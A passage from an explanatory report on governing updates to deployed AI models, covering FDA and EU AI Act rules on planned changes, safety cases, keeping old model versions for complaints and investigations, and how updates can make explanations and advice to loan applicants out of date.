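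Plans fit generative AI less well, because a manufacturer that builds on another company's language model can't list the changes that company will make to it. The FDA published a discussion paper on such devices in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own, but that the discussion paper sets no policy.

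The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. The proposed reform of EU device law would also introduce change control plans, but they would help only with changes that manufacturers can foresee.

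The Act's transition rules could discourage corrections. A credit model that is exempt from the high-risk rules because it was already on the market has had no initial assessment in which to define future changes. Correcting it could therefore bring it under those rules, so a bank that wants to avoid the new duties has a reason to leave a faulty model alone.

A release also affects the safety case, the written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield and colleagues call it a "living document" that developers update, review and reissue after each design change. Using their template, developers assess whether the agreed changes are adequate and were correctly implemented and deployed, and whether the organisation can handle further changes. They also record reasons to doubt each claim. For retrained models, Bloomfield and colleagues expect tests showing that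 the new version performs at least as well as the old one. The bank's update would pass such a test on average but fail it for the self-employed, so the safety case should state the result for each slice.

Gigiu proposes that English hospitals also track whether a model's explanations still match the clinical reasoning that the safety case relied on. Nobody has yet shown that this catches harmful updates, but a large change in the attributions is at least a reason to reread the parts of the safety case that depend on them.

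### Challenges and inquiries that outlast a version

After the bank releases a new model, it will still receive complaints about the old model's decisions, and its reviewers will need the old version to judge them. Reviewers can use the new version to check whether the bank would lend today. Suppose that on correct data the old version gives an applicant a risk of 0.7, the new one gives 0.5, and the threshold for refusal is 0.6. The refusal followed the bank's rules at the time, but the bank can now offer her a loan. It could also rerun its other recent refusals on the new version and invite the people who would now qualify to apply again.

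An investigator needs the old version even more, because repairing the model removes the behaviour under investigation. If the old version is dangerous, the provider can keep it on an isolated computer with no access to live data or tools. The provider can also encrypt it rather than delete it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, so that it can still be rerun later.

Explanations of the old model may not apply to the updated one. In the example, the model was wrong about 13 per cent of self-employed applicants before the update and 23 per cent after it, so the reviewer's warning, which gives the old figure, would be out of date. The bank has to measure the model's declared weaknesses again and replace such warnings on the day of the release.

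Updating the model can also make advice to applicants out of date. Suppose the bank told someone that she would qualify if she paid off 1,000 of debt, because her risk would then fall to 0.55. That counterfactual was accurate when she received it, but she spends six months paying off the debt and the new version of the model puts her risk at 0.63, so she still doesn't qualify. The bank could honour such advice for a stated period, say a year, by approving anyone who followed it and whose circumstances haven't otherwise worsened. If it is unwilling to do that, it should put an expiry date on the advice.
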